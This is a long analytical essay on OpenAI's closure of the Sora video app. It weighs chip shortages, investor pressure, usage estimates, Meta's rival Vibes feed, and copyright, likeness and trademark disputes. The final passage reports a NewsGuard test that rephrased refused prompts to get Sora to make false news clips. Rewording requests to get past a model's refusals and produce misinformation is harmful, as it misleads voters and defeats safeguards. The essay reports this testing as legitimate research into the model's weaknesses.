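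OpenAI's revenue growth then stalled. At the end of November, its annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was about $50 billion. That was roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's plan, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. Annualised figures are a poor guide, though. In September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, put OpenAI's at nearly $70 billion, but Blake reported that OpenAI had since revised that number to $50 billion, partly because of different accounting. OpenAI was also still far from profitable, with widening losses, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

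The third-quarter results are good evidence that OpenAI was right about where it could make more money, but much weaker evidence that closing Sora helped. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* credited newer models and business products for the growth, and The Straits Times also mentioned aggressive price cuts. OpenAI might have grown about as much with Sora still running. The weak autumn casts doubt on Altman's claim that demand is unlimited, since a company that misses its sales targets by a fifth may be short of customers as well as chips. But OpenAI made its decision in March, when it had a strong model on the way and a rival was taking its business.

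### Investors and the planned share sale

OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, possibly as early as the last quarter of 2026. Jin and Toonkel reported that executives began to look at Sora more critically as the company tightened its spending before the sale. Axios thought OpenAI would inevitably cut its flashy, unprofitable products first, and Field described the company as in a "frenzy" to make a profit or at least lose less money. On this view, OpenAI dropped Sora because investors would dislike its losses and controversies.

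Either a chip shortage or investor pressure would have led OpenAI to close an unprofitable video app and put more into tools that businesses pay for, so it is unclear from the closure alone which mattered more. OpenAI's other decisions that spring are better evidence of which did.

On the day it closed Sora, OpenAI also pulled back from handling purchases inside ChatGPT, and would instead show users products to browse. TechFinitive mentioned reports that OpenAI had paused an erotic version of the chatbot. Both would have needed far fewer chips per user than video, so these decisions look more like an attempt to simplify the company, or to make it more respectable, than to save chips.

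Nine days later, Simo announced that OpenAI was buying TBPN, a talk show, as Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) reported. The purchase is hard to reconcile with an order to stop side quests if OpenAI's main concern was its employees' attention, but not if its main concern was chips, because a talk show uses hardly any.

The end of the Disney deal is also easier to explain by OpenAI's need for chips elsewhere than by a wish to please investors. A company about to sell shares would normally want to keep a famous partner. OpenAI could afford to lose Disney's $1 billion, which was less than 1% of what it was raising in its latest funding round, but it also lost Disney's public endorsement.

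On 15 September, Altman ruled out a public share sale in 2026, and OpenAI is now aiming for the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). The delay does not weaken the investor explanation, because in March OpenAI could still have been preparing for a 2026 sale.

The two motives were probably hard to separate inside the company. Investors wanted OpenAI to earn more from its computing power, and moving chips from Sora to Codex was one way to do that. Tangermann overstated the Journal's reporting when writing that it had ruled out Sora's bills as a cause. Jin and Toonkel's article put the need for chips first, but it also listed Sora's losses, its stalled use and the coming share sale.

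### How far to trust the account

OpenAI has an interest in blaming a shortage of chips, because investors would much rather hear that demand exceeds supply than that a heavily promoted app failed. The explanation is also convenient because a company that is always short of chips can use it to justify closing anything.

Most of the other evidence comes from people inside OpenAI. Heath learned that Sora was closing as he was arriving at OpenAI's headquarters to interview the leaders of Codex, the team with the most to gain from the closure. Jin and Toonkel relied largely on unnamed sources, some of whom may have resented Sora's share of the chips for months.

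Even so, the account is more credible than an excuse invented afterwards, because Simo gave her "side quests" speech to employees before OpenAI announced the closure, when it had no decision on Sora to defend in public. Much of what the Journal reported also embarrassed OpenAI. A company protecting its reputation would not have volunteered that its own researchers were puzzled by how it used its most valuable resource.

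A different reason appeared in July, when Altman said on a podcast that he had become "addicted" to TikTok while studying it for Sora and had deleted it after a three-hour session. The Next Web's *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had closed Sora for the same reason. That might explain why OpenAI removed the app's feed, but not why it also closed the API, which had no feed, or cancelled video in ChatGPT.

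### Why video ranked last

A shortage of chips forced OpenAI to give something up, but that did not have to be video. Fortune (2026) pointed out that OpenAI probably would not have dropped Sora so quickly if it had seen "main quest potential" in the product. A complete explanation must also include why OpenAI thought so little of Sora's prospects.

Brockman gave the fullest answer in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, an interview with Kantrowitz. He said OpenAI had two priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that can solve hard problems, and didn't have enough computing power even for those. The Sora models were "a different branch of the tech tree" from the GPT language models. Improving GPT helps with writing, coding, science and spoken conversation, because OpenAI builds all of these on the same system. An improvement to Sora helps with video and perhaps, much later, with the robotics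 research that its team has moved to. If Brockman is right, a chip produces value in more products when it is used to train GPT than when it is used to train Sora.

His argument also explains why OpenAI kept its image generator, which uses a lot of computing and has raised copyright complaints of its own. Brockman said that image generation runs on the GPT architecture, so OpenAI can keep improving it without maintaining a second line of models. But he also said it was very popular in ChatGPT, and popularity alone might have saved it.

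The technology analyst Benedict Evans doubted the strategy before OpenAI announced Sora's closure. Evans (2026) argued that OpenAI's many side projects were attempts to find something more durable than a commodity model, meaning one that customers can easily swap for a competitor's. On that view, OpenAI gave up a chance to build something distinctive in order to compete in a market where rivals can match its products and force down its prices. OpenAI's price cuts later in the year lend this some support. Brockman accepted part of the point. When Kantrowitz asked whether OpenAI might miss something by concentrating on GPT, he replied, "Absolutely, yes," but said a company in this field has to choose.

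Sora would have been a lasting advantage only if people had kept using it and studios had kept supplying characters. Heath reported that OpenAI had run into "many brick walls" when it sought content deals, and the audience was shrinking. Altman has credited Brockman with holding the company to the test "Is this the most important thing?" That test is stricter than opportunity cost, because a project can justify the chips it uses without being the most important thing a company does.

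OpenAI therefore ranked video low partly because it expected limited demand. Chips were already short in late 2025, when the app was still new, but OpenAI rationed clips and kept Sora open. By March, it had much less reason to expect the audience to grow.

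## The view that too few people wanted an AI video feed

Sora's critics think more chips would not have saved it, because people tried the app as a novelty and then left. 404 Media argued that no one wants "slop", the usual insult for low-quality AI-made content, on a service they pay for. Before the closure, Broderick and Bumas wrote in *OpenAI’s Sora 2 started off scorching hot. Things have slowed down since* that such products usually attract a wave of curiosity, then decline steeply as ordinary people get bored, leaving "obsessed power users and trolls".

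404 Media was writing mainly about Disney+, which never showed a Sora clip, so its subscribers had no chance to reject one. Disney's characters never reached the Sora app either. RCTV's *Sora Is Gone. Here's What the Numbers Actually Mean* (2026) therefore made a similar mistake when it concluded from the continued fall in downloads after the Disney deal that even famous characters could not hold Sora's users. The app's own record is better evidence for the critics.

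### Downloads, spending and daily use

The Sora app had 100,000 downloads on its first day, according to data from the analytics firm Appfigures cited in Neowin's *OpenAI to shut down Sora app and APIs* (2026). It reached a million in under five days, faster than ChatGPT had, even though the launch was invitation-only. It then spent 20 days at the top of the US App Store, according to *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps* (Moore, 2026), a ranking by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

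Downloads peaked in November, then fell by 32% in December and another 45% in January, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam*. The table combines download and spending estimates from Appfigures with daily user estimates from Similarweb, another measurement firm. The spending figures come from ContentGrip's *OpenAI’s Sora app hits a wall after early success*, the February downloads from ContentGrip's *OpenAI shuts down Sora app after six months*, and the daily users from Dailey's *OpenAI’s Sora now sits at #71 in the US App Store*.

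| Month | Downloads | In-app spending | Daily users |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 0.5 million | – | – |
| October 2025 | 2.5 million | – | – |
| November 2025 | 3.2 million | – | 1 million at the peak |
| December 2025 | 2.2 million | $540,000 | 750,000 |
| January 2026 | 1.2 million | $367,000 | – |
| February 2026 | 1.1 million | – | – |

Downloads totaled about 9.6 million by the end of January. The September figure looks too high, because the app launched on the last day of that month and had only 100,000 downloads that day. Appfigures may have counted some early October downloads in September.

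People had spent $1.4 million in the app by the end of January, or about 15 cents per download, with $1.1 million of the total coming from the United States. Spending had reached roughly $2.1 million by the time OpenAI announced the closure. Ubergizmo's *OpenAI discontinues Sora* (2026) describes this as too little to offset the computing costs.

The app was small when OpenAI closed it, but downloads and spending were no longer collapsing. February's downloads were only about 6% below January's, and the $700,000 that users spent between the end of January and the closure was close to January's monthly rate.

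Sora was very small compared with the apps it imitated. Broderick and Bumas noted that TikTok had over 18 million downloads in December and that YouTube had 5 million, even though YouTube is nearly two decades old and comes preinstalled on many phones. Sora's users spent an average of 13 minutes a day on it in early December, compared with 90 minutes for TikTok users, according to figures Dailey cited from the measurement firm Sensor Tower.

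An app can recover from a steep fall in use after a loud launch. Meta launched Threads, its rival to Twitter, in July 2023, and American users' average daily time on the app dropped from 21 minutes to six within a week of its peak (Fortune, 2023). Threads went on to gain hundreds of millions of users, with much help from Instagram. Investors in social apps expect such spikes. Andreessen Horowitz advised founders in *Do You Have Lightning In a Bottle?* (2023) to look for growth at or above some baseline in almost every month, and for good retention, meaning that new users keep coming back. The Sora app's downloads fell for three months in a row.

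### How outsiders estimate an app's use

OpenAI did not regularly publish figures for the app, so nearly everything known about its audience comes from outside firms' estimates. These firms use different methods to estimate downloads and daily use.

Apple and Google rank apps by popularity but do not publish exact download counts. Measurement firms get real counts from some developers and use them to estimate how many downloads usually go with each position in the rankings. If the tenth app on a chart had 50,000 downloads in a day and the twelfth had 40,000, the eleventh probably had about 45,000.

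Firms estimate how many people still open an app by using panels, samples of phones that report which apps their owners use, because download rankings don't measure this. If a panel of 100,000 phones stands for 500 million, each phone represents 5,000. If 200 of them open Sora on a given day, the firm reports a million daily users. Chance alone could make that estimate wrong by about 14% either way. A bigger problem is that people who join panels may like new apps more than other people do, and a larger panel would not correct for that.

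Estimates of Sora's audience differed by far more than 14%. Similarweb's count of daily users on iPhone and Android worldwide peaked in the first half of November, then stayed at around 750,000 into early December, according to Aigazine's *OpenAI Sora daily users hit 1M peak then settle at 750K*. The Wall Street Journal reported that the app grew to about a million users and then fell to around 500,000, according to a summary in The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*. But two weeks before OpenAI announced the closure, Moore cited a Sensor Tower estimate of more than three million daily users and a chart showing the number still rising.

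Moore's figure is the best evidence against the critics. TBPN Digest's *Andreessen Horowitz's Olivia Moore on top 100 consumer AI apps* (2026) summarises an interview in which she said she believed Sora had more daily users than any other mobile app for generating video. She thought Sora had failed as a social network but had lasted as a creative tool because the model was good and cameos brought people back.

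The Journal's figure is probably closer to the truth, because its reporters had sources inside OpenAI, which could count its own users without a panel. Fast Company Middle East's *Sora never understood what makes social media work* cited another outside estimate of slightly more than a million weekly users in early 2026, which also points to a smaller audience, since an app cannot have more users in a day than in that whole week. Moore's own ranking of the 50 mobile AI apps with the most monthly users did not include Sora. Even so, half a million daily users is an audience, and the critics are wrong to write as if no one had stayed.

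After the closure, RCTV reported that only 2% of new users were still using the app after seven days and 1% after 30, crediting the data to Sensor Tower by way of Moore. If those rates had held throughout, 10 million downloads would have left about 100,000 daily users, plus whoever had just installed the app. Even the Journal's low estimate is several times higher. RCTV did not say which months or countries the figures covered, so they are a poor basis for claims about Sora's users as a whole.

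Download estimates can change too. Using earlier Appfigures data, Broderick and Bumas put December's downloads at 3.2 million, with 1.5 million on iPhones and 1.7 million on Android. Appfigures later put the month's total at 2.2 million. The widely quoted 32% drop in December depends on that later total, since downloads hardly fell on the earlier count. The iPhone figures alone still show a decline, from 2.7 million by the end of October to 1.9 million in November and 1.5 million in December.

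Sources also disagree about when Sora peaked, mostly because they measure different things. Its App Store ranking and iPhone downloads were highest in October. Total downloads and daily users peaked in November, after the Android version launched with 470,000 first-day installs. Spending peaked in December, partly because OpenAI only began selling packs of extra clips on 31 October, at $4 for ten. Estimates of the peak's size also conflict. Moore put it at about six million downloads a month when the app led the App Store, nearly twice Appfigures' figure for its best month.

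The in-app spending figures leave out most of what Sora earned. DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reported that most of its revenue came from subscribers to OpenAI's paid plans. Someone who paid OpenAI $200 a month on its website, mainly to use Sora, added nothing to Appfigures' total. A thousand such customers would have brought in $200,000 a month, more than half of the app's January total. App estimates also exclude people who used Sora on the web and companies that paid for the API. The $2.1 million figure is a fair measure of what people paid inside the app, though some accounts of the closure imply that it was Sora's total revenue.

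### Made in Sora, watched elsewhere

According to Axios, OpenAI had hoped to build a social network around sharing AI videos. Such a network needs viewers, but Fast Company Middle East argued that Sora satisfied its users' "creative itch, not their consumptive desires". Users might love seeing themselves on a spaceship, and their friends might enjoy a clip or two, but few others would want to watch.

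Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, used an old rule of thumb to explain the problem: about 90% of an online service's users only consume, 9% edit or share, and 1% create. In *Sora, AI Bicycles, and Meta Disruption*, he placed Sora with the 9%, because it made remixing and sharing easy, and Meta's Vibes with the 90%. As a viewer, he preferred Vibes, and the Sora app felt to him like "a parlor trick".

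Thompson then changed his mind when he saw how far ahead Sora was in the App Store. He quoted another writer, M.G. Siegler, who had been hooked by Sora because its clips were often funny and full of his friends' cameos. By the time the app had fallen down the charts, Thompson had changed his mind again, and Dailey quoted him as saying that AI content "will never be human, which is what humans want most of all".

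Siegler's enjoyment depended on knowing the people in the clips. Moore found that AI content was spreading mostly in private, with friends sending one another songs, pictures and Sora videos as in-jokes, according to TBPN Digest. People who use Sora this way may be very fond of it, but they have little reason to scroll through strangers' clips. Moore thought that AI social networks had failed because they lacked the emotional stakes people feel when they post real photos of themselves.

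Sora users who wanted a larger audience for their clips had good reason to post them elsewhere. Sacra's *Why Sora failed* put Instagram at three billion monthly users and TikTok at two billion, compared with about five million for the Sora app, and noted that people mostly watched AI videos on those two services. OpenAI had made reposting easy. Broderick and Bumas saw the logic of this, since every repost was free publicity for Sora, but the views and engagement went to its rivals.

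Unlike ordinary reposting, this arrangement left OpenAI paying for the computing behind every free clip, while TikTok and Instagram could sell advertising against the clips that did well there. TikTok's users film their videos at their own expense, and TikTok earns money from the advertisements shown alongside them. Newport, in *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?*, described Altman as betting the company on selling "ads against AI slop", but OpenAI could not have won that bet while its best clips were attracting viewers to other companies' apps.

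Interest in Sora clips faded on those apps too. Instagram and YouTube accounts that collected them had their biggest successes in the first week or two after the launch, and one popular Instagram account stopped posting after a few weeks. In the first half of December, Broderick and Bumas found only 20 YouTube videos tagged as Sora's that had passed a million views. Their search missed untagged clips, and there may have been many, because makers have little reason to advertise the tool they used.

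People do watch AI video when it appears among other things. Broderick and Bumas found that four of the ten leading YouTube channels in the summer of 2025, before Sora 2 came out, contained only AI-generated videos. This is evidence against the claim that nobody wants to watch AI video, but it is consistent with few people wanting a separate app that shows only AI video. TikTok users who are bored by an AI clip can swipe to a person cooking dinner, while Sora users could only swipe to another AI clip.

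### Whether OpenAI's own restrictions drove people away

The invitation requirement, the tighter rules on famous characters from October and the daily limit on free clips from late November could also have reduced the app's use. If these restrictions caused the decline, the critics are wrong to attribute it to a lack of interest. The dates help to show whether they did.

The invitation requirement explains very little of the decline. OpenAI began to relax it in early November, which should have increased iPhone downloads if many people had been waiting to get in. Instead, iPhone downloads fell by about 30% that month. The high number of Android downloads on the first day shows that some people had been waiting for a version that worked on their phones, but the surge did not last. In the United States, Sora's biggest market, its daily downloads were behind TikTok's within a week of the Android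 launch.

The content rules are harder to dismiss as a cause of the decline. Clips of characters such as SpongeBob and Pikachu had helped the app spread, and ContentGrip argued that with fewer familiar characters, people made fewer videos worth sharing. Popular reposts began to decline at about the same time as the new rules came in, so either boredom or the missing characters could explain it. But the largest falls in downloads came in December and January, two or three months after the main change. The rules could have had a delayed effect, since fewer viral clips would later bring in fewer new users. That would partly support the critics, because it would mean that many people had come for the familiar characters and were much less interested in what Sora could make without them.

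The limit on free clips came too late to explain the first loss of users. Similarweb's estimate of daily users had already dropped to around 750,000 by mid-November. OpenAI also didn't limit how many clips an adult could watch, so anyone who enjoyed the feed could have kept scrolling. The limit would mainly have annoyed the people who made the most clips, and they could buy more for 40 cents each. At that price, all the money people ever spent in the app would have paid for about five million clips, or roughly one for every two downloads.

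More computing power would therefore have let people make more videos with Sora, but it would probably not have brought them many more viewers. The critics are right on this point. But a lack of viewers does not explain why OpenAI also closed the API. The app could also have used many chips despite its small audience, since each clip takes far more computing than a written answer.

### Meta's Vibes

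At almost the same time, in September 2025, Meta added a similar feed called Vibes to its Meta AI app. Vibes showed only short AI-generated videos, and people could also make and remix clips in the app. Critics had the same doubts about it as about Sora. Dorn (2025), in *Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta's new AI slop feed*, considered whether TikTok's model could work when nearly everyone involved was a bot.

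Similarweb estimated that the Meta AI app passed 2.7 million daily users within weeks, according to Dataconomy's *Meta AI app surges past 2.7 million daily users* (2025). That was well above its estimate of Sora's peak. But Meta AI is also a chatbot, so many of those people may never have opened Vibes. Dataconomy added that some of the growth may have come from people who wanted to try Sora but had no invitation.

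Meta later reported that people generated three times as much content in the Meta AI app in the last quarter of 2025 as they had a year earlier. Social Media Today's *Do you want to scroll through an endless feed* found the comparison misleading, because a year earlier the app had no Vibes and no simple way to make AI videos. Still, Meta was pleased enough to start testing Vibes as a separate app in February 2026, according to eWeek's *Meta Tests Standalone ‘Vibes’ App to Compete With OpenAI’s Sora* (2026). *Meta Vibes* (Kata, 2026) lists Mexico and Brazil among the test countries.

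Meta stayed in video generation after OpenAI left. On 7 July 2026, more than three months after OpenAI announced Sora's closure, Meta presented a new video model with sound in *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video*. It is unclear how many people now watch Vibes, or whether the separate app spread beyond the trials.

Meta's decision to keep Vibes running is weak evidence that people want an AI-only feed, because its large advertising business means it can afford to keep an unpopular one for much longer than OpenAI could. Meta also owns Instagram, so it keeps the viewer when someone reposts a Vibes clip there. The growth Meta reported was in clips that people made, and Sora always had enough people who wanted to make clips.

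## The view that copyright and likeness disputes made Sora a liability

Many of the clips people most wanted to make with Sora showed characters and celebrities that OpenAI had no permission to use. Within a month of the Sora app's launch, Hollywood studios, talent agencies, the actors' union, the families of dead celebrities, Japanese media companies and the company Cameo had all objected. One version of this view is that OpenAI closed Sora to end such disputes before selling shares to the public. Another is that the disputes had already taken away much of the app's appeal, because OpenAI responded by blocking the clips that had made it popular.

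### Four kinds of claim

The objectors relied on four different legal rights, and OpenAI could deal with some of them much more easily than others.

| Claim | Who can make it | What it concerns | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright in characters | The company that owns the character | The finished clip | A SpongeBob video |
| Copyright in training data | Anyone whose work a developer copied | The material used to train the model | YouTube creators' videos |
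| Likeness rights | The person shown or, in some places, their heirs | A face, voice or name | Videos of Martin Luther King Jr. |
| Trademark | The business that trades under the name | The name of a product or feature | "Cameo" |

An American copyright owner has the exclusive right to copy a work, distribute it and make new works based on it, according to *When AI Draws Batman*, an article from Brooklyn Law School. Copyright can also protect characters themselves, so a new SpongeBob clip may infringe even if it copies no scene from the show. Stanford law professor Mark Lemley said in CNBC's *AI Sam Altman and the Sora copyright gamble* (2025) that many of the cartoon clips would infringe and that OpenAI was inviting lawsuits.

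It is less clear whether the user or the company would be liable. Midjourney, an image generator that several studios have sued, argues that it cannot police tens of millions of users and has to rely on notices from copyright owners, according to Bloomberg Law's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation*. American law protects websites that host users' uploads, as long as they remove infringing material when the owner complains. But Sora made the videos itself, so OpenAI would have had trouble claiming that it was only a host.

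Training data raises a separate question, because a developer copies works to train a model even if the model never reproduces them. OpenAI has said that it trained the first Sora on publicly available and licensed videos, but has not identified them. Its main defence would be fair use, which allows some unlicensed copying. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount copied and the harm to the owner's market. *OpenAI’s “Sora” Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate* (2025), an article in a Harvard law journal, identified The New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI as a case that could decide whether training Sora required a licence. That lawsuit is about ChatGPT and newspaper articles, so giving up video would not protect OpenAI from an unfavourable ruling.

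Likeness rights, rather than copyright, protect a person's face, and in the United States they come mostly from state law. Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* (2025) explained that in California, heirs control the use of a celebrity's likeness for 70 years after the celebrity's death. The state also passed a law in 2024 that requires performers' consent for digital replicas of them, according to MPR News (2025). Free speech limits these rights by protecting much satire and commentary about public figures.

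A trademark claim concerns whether customers will be confused about who is behind a product, not what a clip shows. A company can usually resolve the claim by choosing another name.

### From opt-out towards opt-in

When OpenAI launched the Sora app, users could put a living person's face in a clip only if that person had opted in, but they could generate characters unless the owner opted out. Haynes Boone's *Bloom in CNBC on OpenAI’s Copyright Gamble* (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI gave some studios and talent agencies the chance to opt out before the launch. Jason Bloom, a copyright lawyer at the firm, considered this unusual because companies normally have to get explicit permission first.

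The opt-out rule gave users thousands of familiar characters on the first day, whereas asking every owner for permission would have taken months or years. But it also left owners to find out about the app and object. Ray Seilie, an entertainment lawyer, told The Spokesman-Review that owners have no such duty and that anyone who uses their work without asking does so "at their own risk".

Users quickly made clips based on *Dragon Ball Z*, *Rick and Morty* and other series, Cartoon Brew reported. In one, SpongeBob cooked illegal drugs. The talent agency CAA called Sora 2 a serious risk to its clients, and two other large agencies, WME and UTA, opted out all their clients, according to the filmmaking site CineD. Sean Astin, president of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, said the opt-out policy threatened "the economic foundation of our entire industry".

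OpenAI began to retreat on 3 October, three days after the launch. In *Sora update #1*, a post on his personal blog, Altman promised copyright owners "more granular control" over their characters, similar to the opt-in rule for people. Owners would be able to specify how a character could appear, or ban it altogether. Altman warned that some forbidden clips would still get through. He also said many owners were excited about this "interactive fan fiction" and expected to benefit from it.

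In the same post, Altman offered to share revenue with owners who allowed their characters in Sora. He said OpenAI first had to find a way to make money from video, because people were making far more clips than it had expected, often for tiny audiences. Paying owners would have added to the cost of clips that were already expensive to make. OpenAI's other way to satisfy owners was to block their characters, which made the app less attractive.

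The Motion Picture Association, which represents the major Hollywood studios, was not satisfied with a promise. On 6 October, its chairman, Charles Rivkin, said in *MPA Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recent Release of Sora 2* (2025) that infringing videos had "proliferated" on Sora and social media. He said that preventing infringement was OpenAI's responsibility, not the copyright owners', and demanded immediate action, but he did not ask for money or threaten to sue.

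OpenAI tightened its rules on famous characters that month, but the complaints continued. In mid-November, Fortune (2025) still described the app as full of clips that no studio or agency would have approved.

### Dead celebrities and living actors

The opt-in rule for faces did not cover the dead. Michigan Public reported that users made clips of Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy, Kurt Cobain and Malcolm X. Some of the worst clips showed Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store, speeding away from police or making racist remarks, and they spread well beyond the Sora app.

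After King's estate complained, the estate and OpenAI announced on 16 October that users could no longer generate his likeness while the company strengthened its safeguards for historical figures. OpenAI said there were strong free speech interests in depicting such people, but that their families should ultimately have control. *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* (2025), a note from a University of North Carolina law journal, described the block as a pause.

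Although OpenAI did not extend the opt-in rule to everyone who had died, other estates could ask it to exclude the people they represented, according to Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr*. The same opt-out approach had angered the studios two weeks earlier. Families were in a worse position to use it because they may learn of a clip only when a stranger sends it to them, while studios have lawyers who look for misuse of their characters.

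After clips of her father, the actor Robin Williams, spread on social media, Zelda Williams asked people on Instagram to "just stop sending me AI videos of my dad". King's daughter Bernice agreed with her. Relatives of the basketball player Kobe Bryant, the actor Paul Walker and the comedian George Carlin also asked OpenAI to act. A block on new clips would have helped these families, but it could not remove copies people were already sharing elsewhere.

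Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*, complained that Sora users generated his likeness during the first weeks. He was alive and had never agreed to appear, so OpenAI's own rule should have protected him. On 20 October, OpenAI issued a joint statement with Cranston, SAG-AFTRA, CAA, UTA and the agents' trade association. OpenAI "expressed regret for these unintentional generations" and said it had strengthened its safeguards, according to the text in Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections* (2025).

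TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails* reported that Cranston thanked OpenAI and Astin called the outcome "a positive resolution". OpenAI and the union also backed the NO FAKES Act, a proposed federal law on digital replicas. OpenAI gave up little by supporting it, since its rules already required consent from living people. By the end of October, OpenAI had largely resolved its dispute with actors over their faces and voices, but the dispute over the films and shows they appeared in continued.

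### Claims about training data

The Content Overseas Distribution Association (CODA) complained on behalf of Japanese companies on 27 October. The Japanese government had encouraged its creation in 2002 to promote the country's media abroad and fight piracy, and its members include the animation house Studio Ghibli and the games company Square Enix. CODA said that much of Sora 2's output closely resembled Japanese works, and concluded that OpenAI must have trained on them. It asked OpenAI to stop training on members' content without permission and to respond sincerely to their complaints about particular clips.

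CODA also argued that the opt-out rule conflicts with Japanese law, which it said generally requires permission in advance and does not let a company avoid liability by offering to stop later. This objection is well founded for clips that reproduce a character. Training is more complicated, because Japan has an unusually broad copyright exception for data analysis that covers much machine learning. The exception has limits, and CODA seems to have had them in mind when it said that copying during training "may" infringe where the model goes on to produce similar works.

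Altman had praised Japan's "remarkable creative output" in his post of 3 October and noted how deeply attached Sora's users were to it. This was presumably a courtesy, but it also showed that he knew what people were generating. His promise of finer control could help a Japanese studio keep its characters out of new clips, but it did nothing about works OpenAI had already used in training, because a company cannot easily remove individual videos from a finished model.

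American creators raised the same issue in court. On 3 April 2026, a group of YouTube creators filed proposed class actions against OpenAI, Amazon and Apple, accusing them of taking millions of videos to train their video models (Berg, 2026, *YouTube Creators Say Amazon, OpenAI, Apple Scrape For AI*). AI Law Wiki's *Ted Entertainment v OpenAI Inc* lists the company behind the comedy channel h3h3 Productions and two golf channels among the plaintiffs in the OpenAI case.

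The creators accuse OpenAI of bypassing YouTube's technical measures against downloading. American law restricts breaking such protections as well as copying, so they may avoid part of the argument over fair use. They still have to prove that OpenAI took their videos. In the *Class Action Complaint*, they allege this "on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that they have reason to believe it but no direct knowledge of it.

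The creators sued ten days after OpenAI announced Sora's closure, so their case cannot have caused the decision. But it shows that a company can still face claims over how it built a product after closing it.

### The Cameo lawsuit

Cameo has sold personal video messages from celebrities since 2017. OpenAI gave the same name to the Sora app's main feature. On 10 October 2025, Cameo asked OpenAI to choose another name. OpenAI refused on 22 October, and Cameo sued six days later.

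Cameo had to show that it owned a valid trademark, that OpenAI was using it to offer a product and that customers were likely to be confused. OpenAI did not dispute that it was using the same word. In the *Order Granting Application for Temporary Restraining Order*, Judge Eumi Lee of the US District Court for the Northern District of California concentrated on the likelihood of confusion. The boxer and internet personality Jake Paul and the investor Mark Cuban had both sold messages through Cameo and let Sora users generate them. A fan could therefore get a birthday greeting from either man on both services, and the real and generated greetings would look much the same. The "Sora" watermark did not rule out confusion, because people might think the two companies had formed a partnership.

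Cameo had little evidence that anyone had actually been confused. Some people had tagged its accounts in posts about Sora clips, and at least one had sent it a customer service question meant for OpenAI. Lee gave this evidence little weight, but Cameo did not need to prove actual confusion that early in the case.

OpenAI argued that it used "cameo" only as an ordinary English word for a short video appearance. Lee pointed out that the dictionary definitions in evidence were narrower. One described a brief appearance by a prominent actor, whereas Sora's feature could put anyone, or their pet, into any scene. She added that if people online now used the word more broadly, they might have learned that usage from Cameo.

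On 21 November, Lee temporarily barred OpenAI from using the name. OpenAI then renamed the feature "characters", according to Particle.news' *Judge Blocks OpenAI From Using 'Cameo' for Sora Video Feature*. In December, Lee extended the ban by 45 days while she considered a longer one, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Temporary Ban on ‘Cameo’ Branding Extended in IP Suit* (2025). On 14 February 2026, she granted a preliminary injunction that also covers confusingly similar names and lasts while the case continues, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Blocked From Using ‘Cameo’ Name in Sora Trademark Lawsuit* (2026). Engadget's *Federal court rules that OpenAI must stop using the term 'Cameo'* reported that OpenAI said it disagreed that anyone could own the word.

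OpenAI filed notice of an appeal on 11 March, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Taking Trademark Suit ‘Cameo’ Label Ban to Ninth Circuit* (2026). That was less than two weeks before it announced Sora's closure. OpenAI may still have expected to need the name "Cameo", or its lawyers may have been keeping the option open, since it had only 30 days from the ruling to file.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Drops Appeal of ‘Cameo’ Trademark Ban After Sora Shutdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI moved to drop the appeal on 16 April because it was closing Sora. Cameo's main lawsuit was still open then. A trademark owner can seek money for past use as well as a ban on future use, so the closure did not automatically end the case.

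Cameo won the clearest legal victory over Sora, but the win barely changed the product. OpenAI only had to rename a feature, and it had already done so four months before it decided to close the app.

### Why no studio sued

No studio appears to have sued OpenAI over Sora. Fortune found no such lawsuit by 14 November 2025, six weeks after the launch, and there is no sign of one since. The studios were willing to sue other AI companies. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. had sued Midjourney earlier that year, and in September they sued MiniMax, a Chinese company that advertised its video generator as "a Hollywood studio in your pocket".

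The Motion Picture Association also stopped short of sending OpenAI a formal legal demand. It sent its first cease-and-desist letter to a major AI company in February 2026, to ByteDance, which owns the video model Seedance, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026).

OpenAI probably avoided a lawsuit partly because it gave way so quickly, and partly because it had something to offer the studios, which gave those already discussing Sora with it a reason to hold off. The studios also had time to wait, since American copyright owners generally have three years to sue, and a win against Midjourney would have strengthened a later case against OpenAI.

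OpenAI still faced some risk, though damages alone would probably not have worried it. American courts can award up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement. If a studio had proved that Sora deliberately infringed 1,000 works, the maximum would have been $150 million, a small sum compared with what OpenAI was raising from investors. A court order to stop offering the model until it could reliably block protected characters would have been a greater threat to Sora.

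### Deceptive and abusive clips

Critics also worried about clips that didn't infringe copyright. A fake news report about an election might mislead voters without using a famous character or a real person's face.

NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, tested how readily Sora 2 would make such clips. In *OpenAI's Sora*, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025) described how two analysts typed 20 false claims into the app as plain statements. The claims had all spread between 24 September and 10 October 2025. If Sora refused one, the analysts tried up to two other wordings, such as asking for a news report or replacing "ICE agent" with "immigration official".

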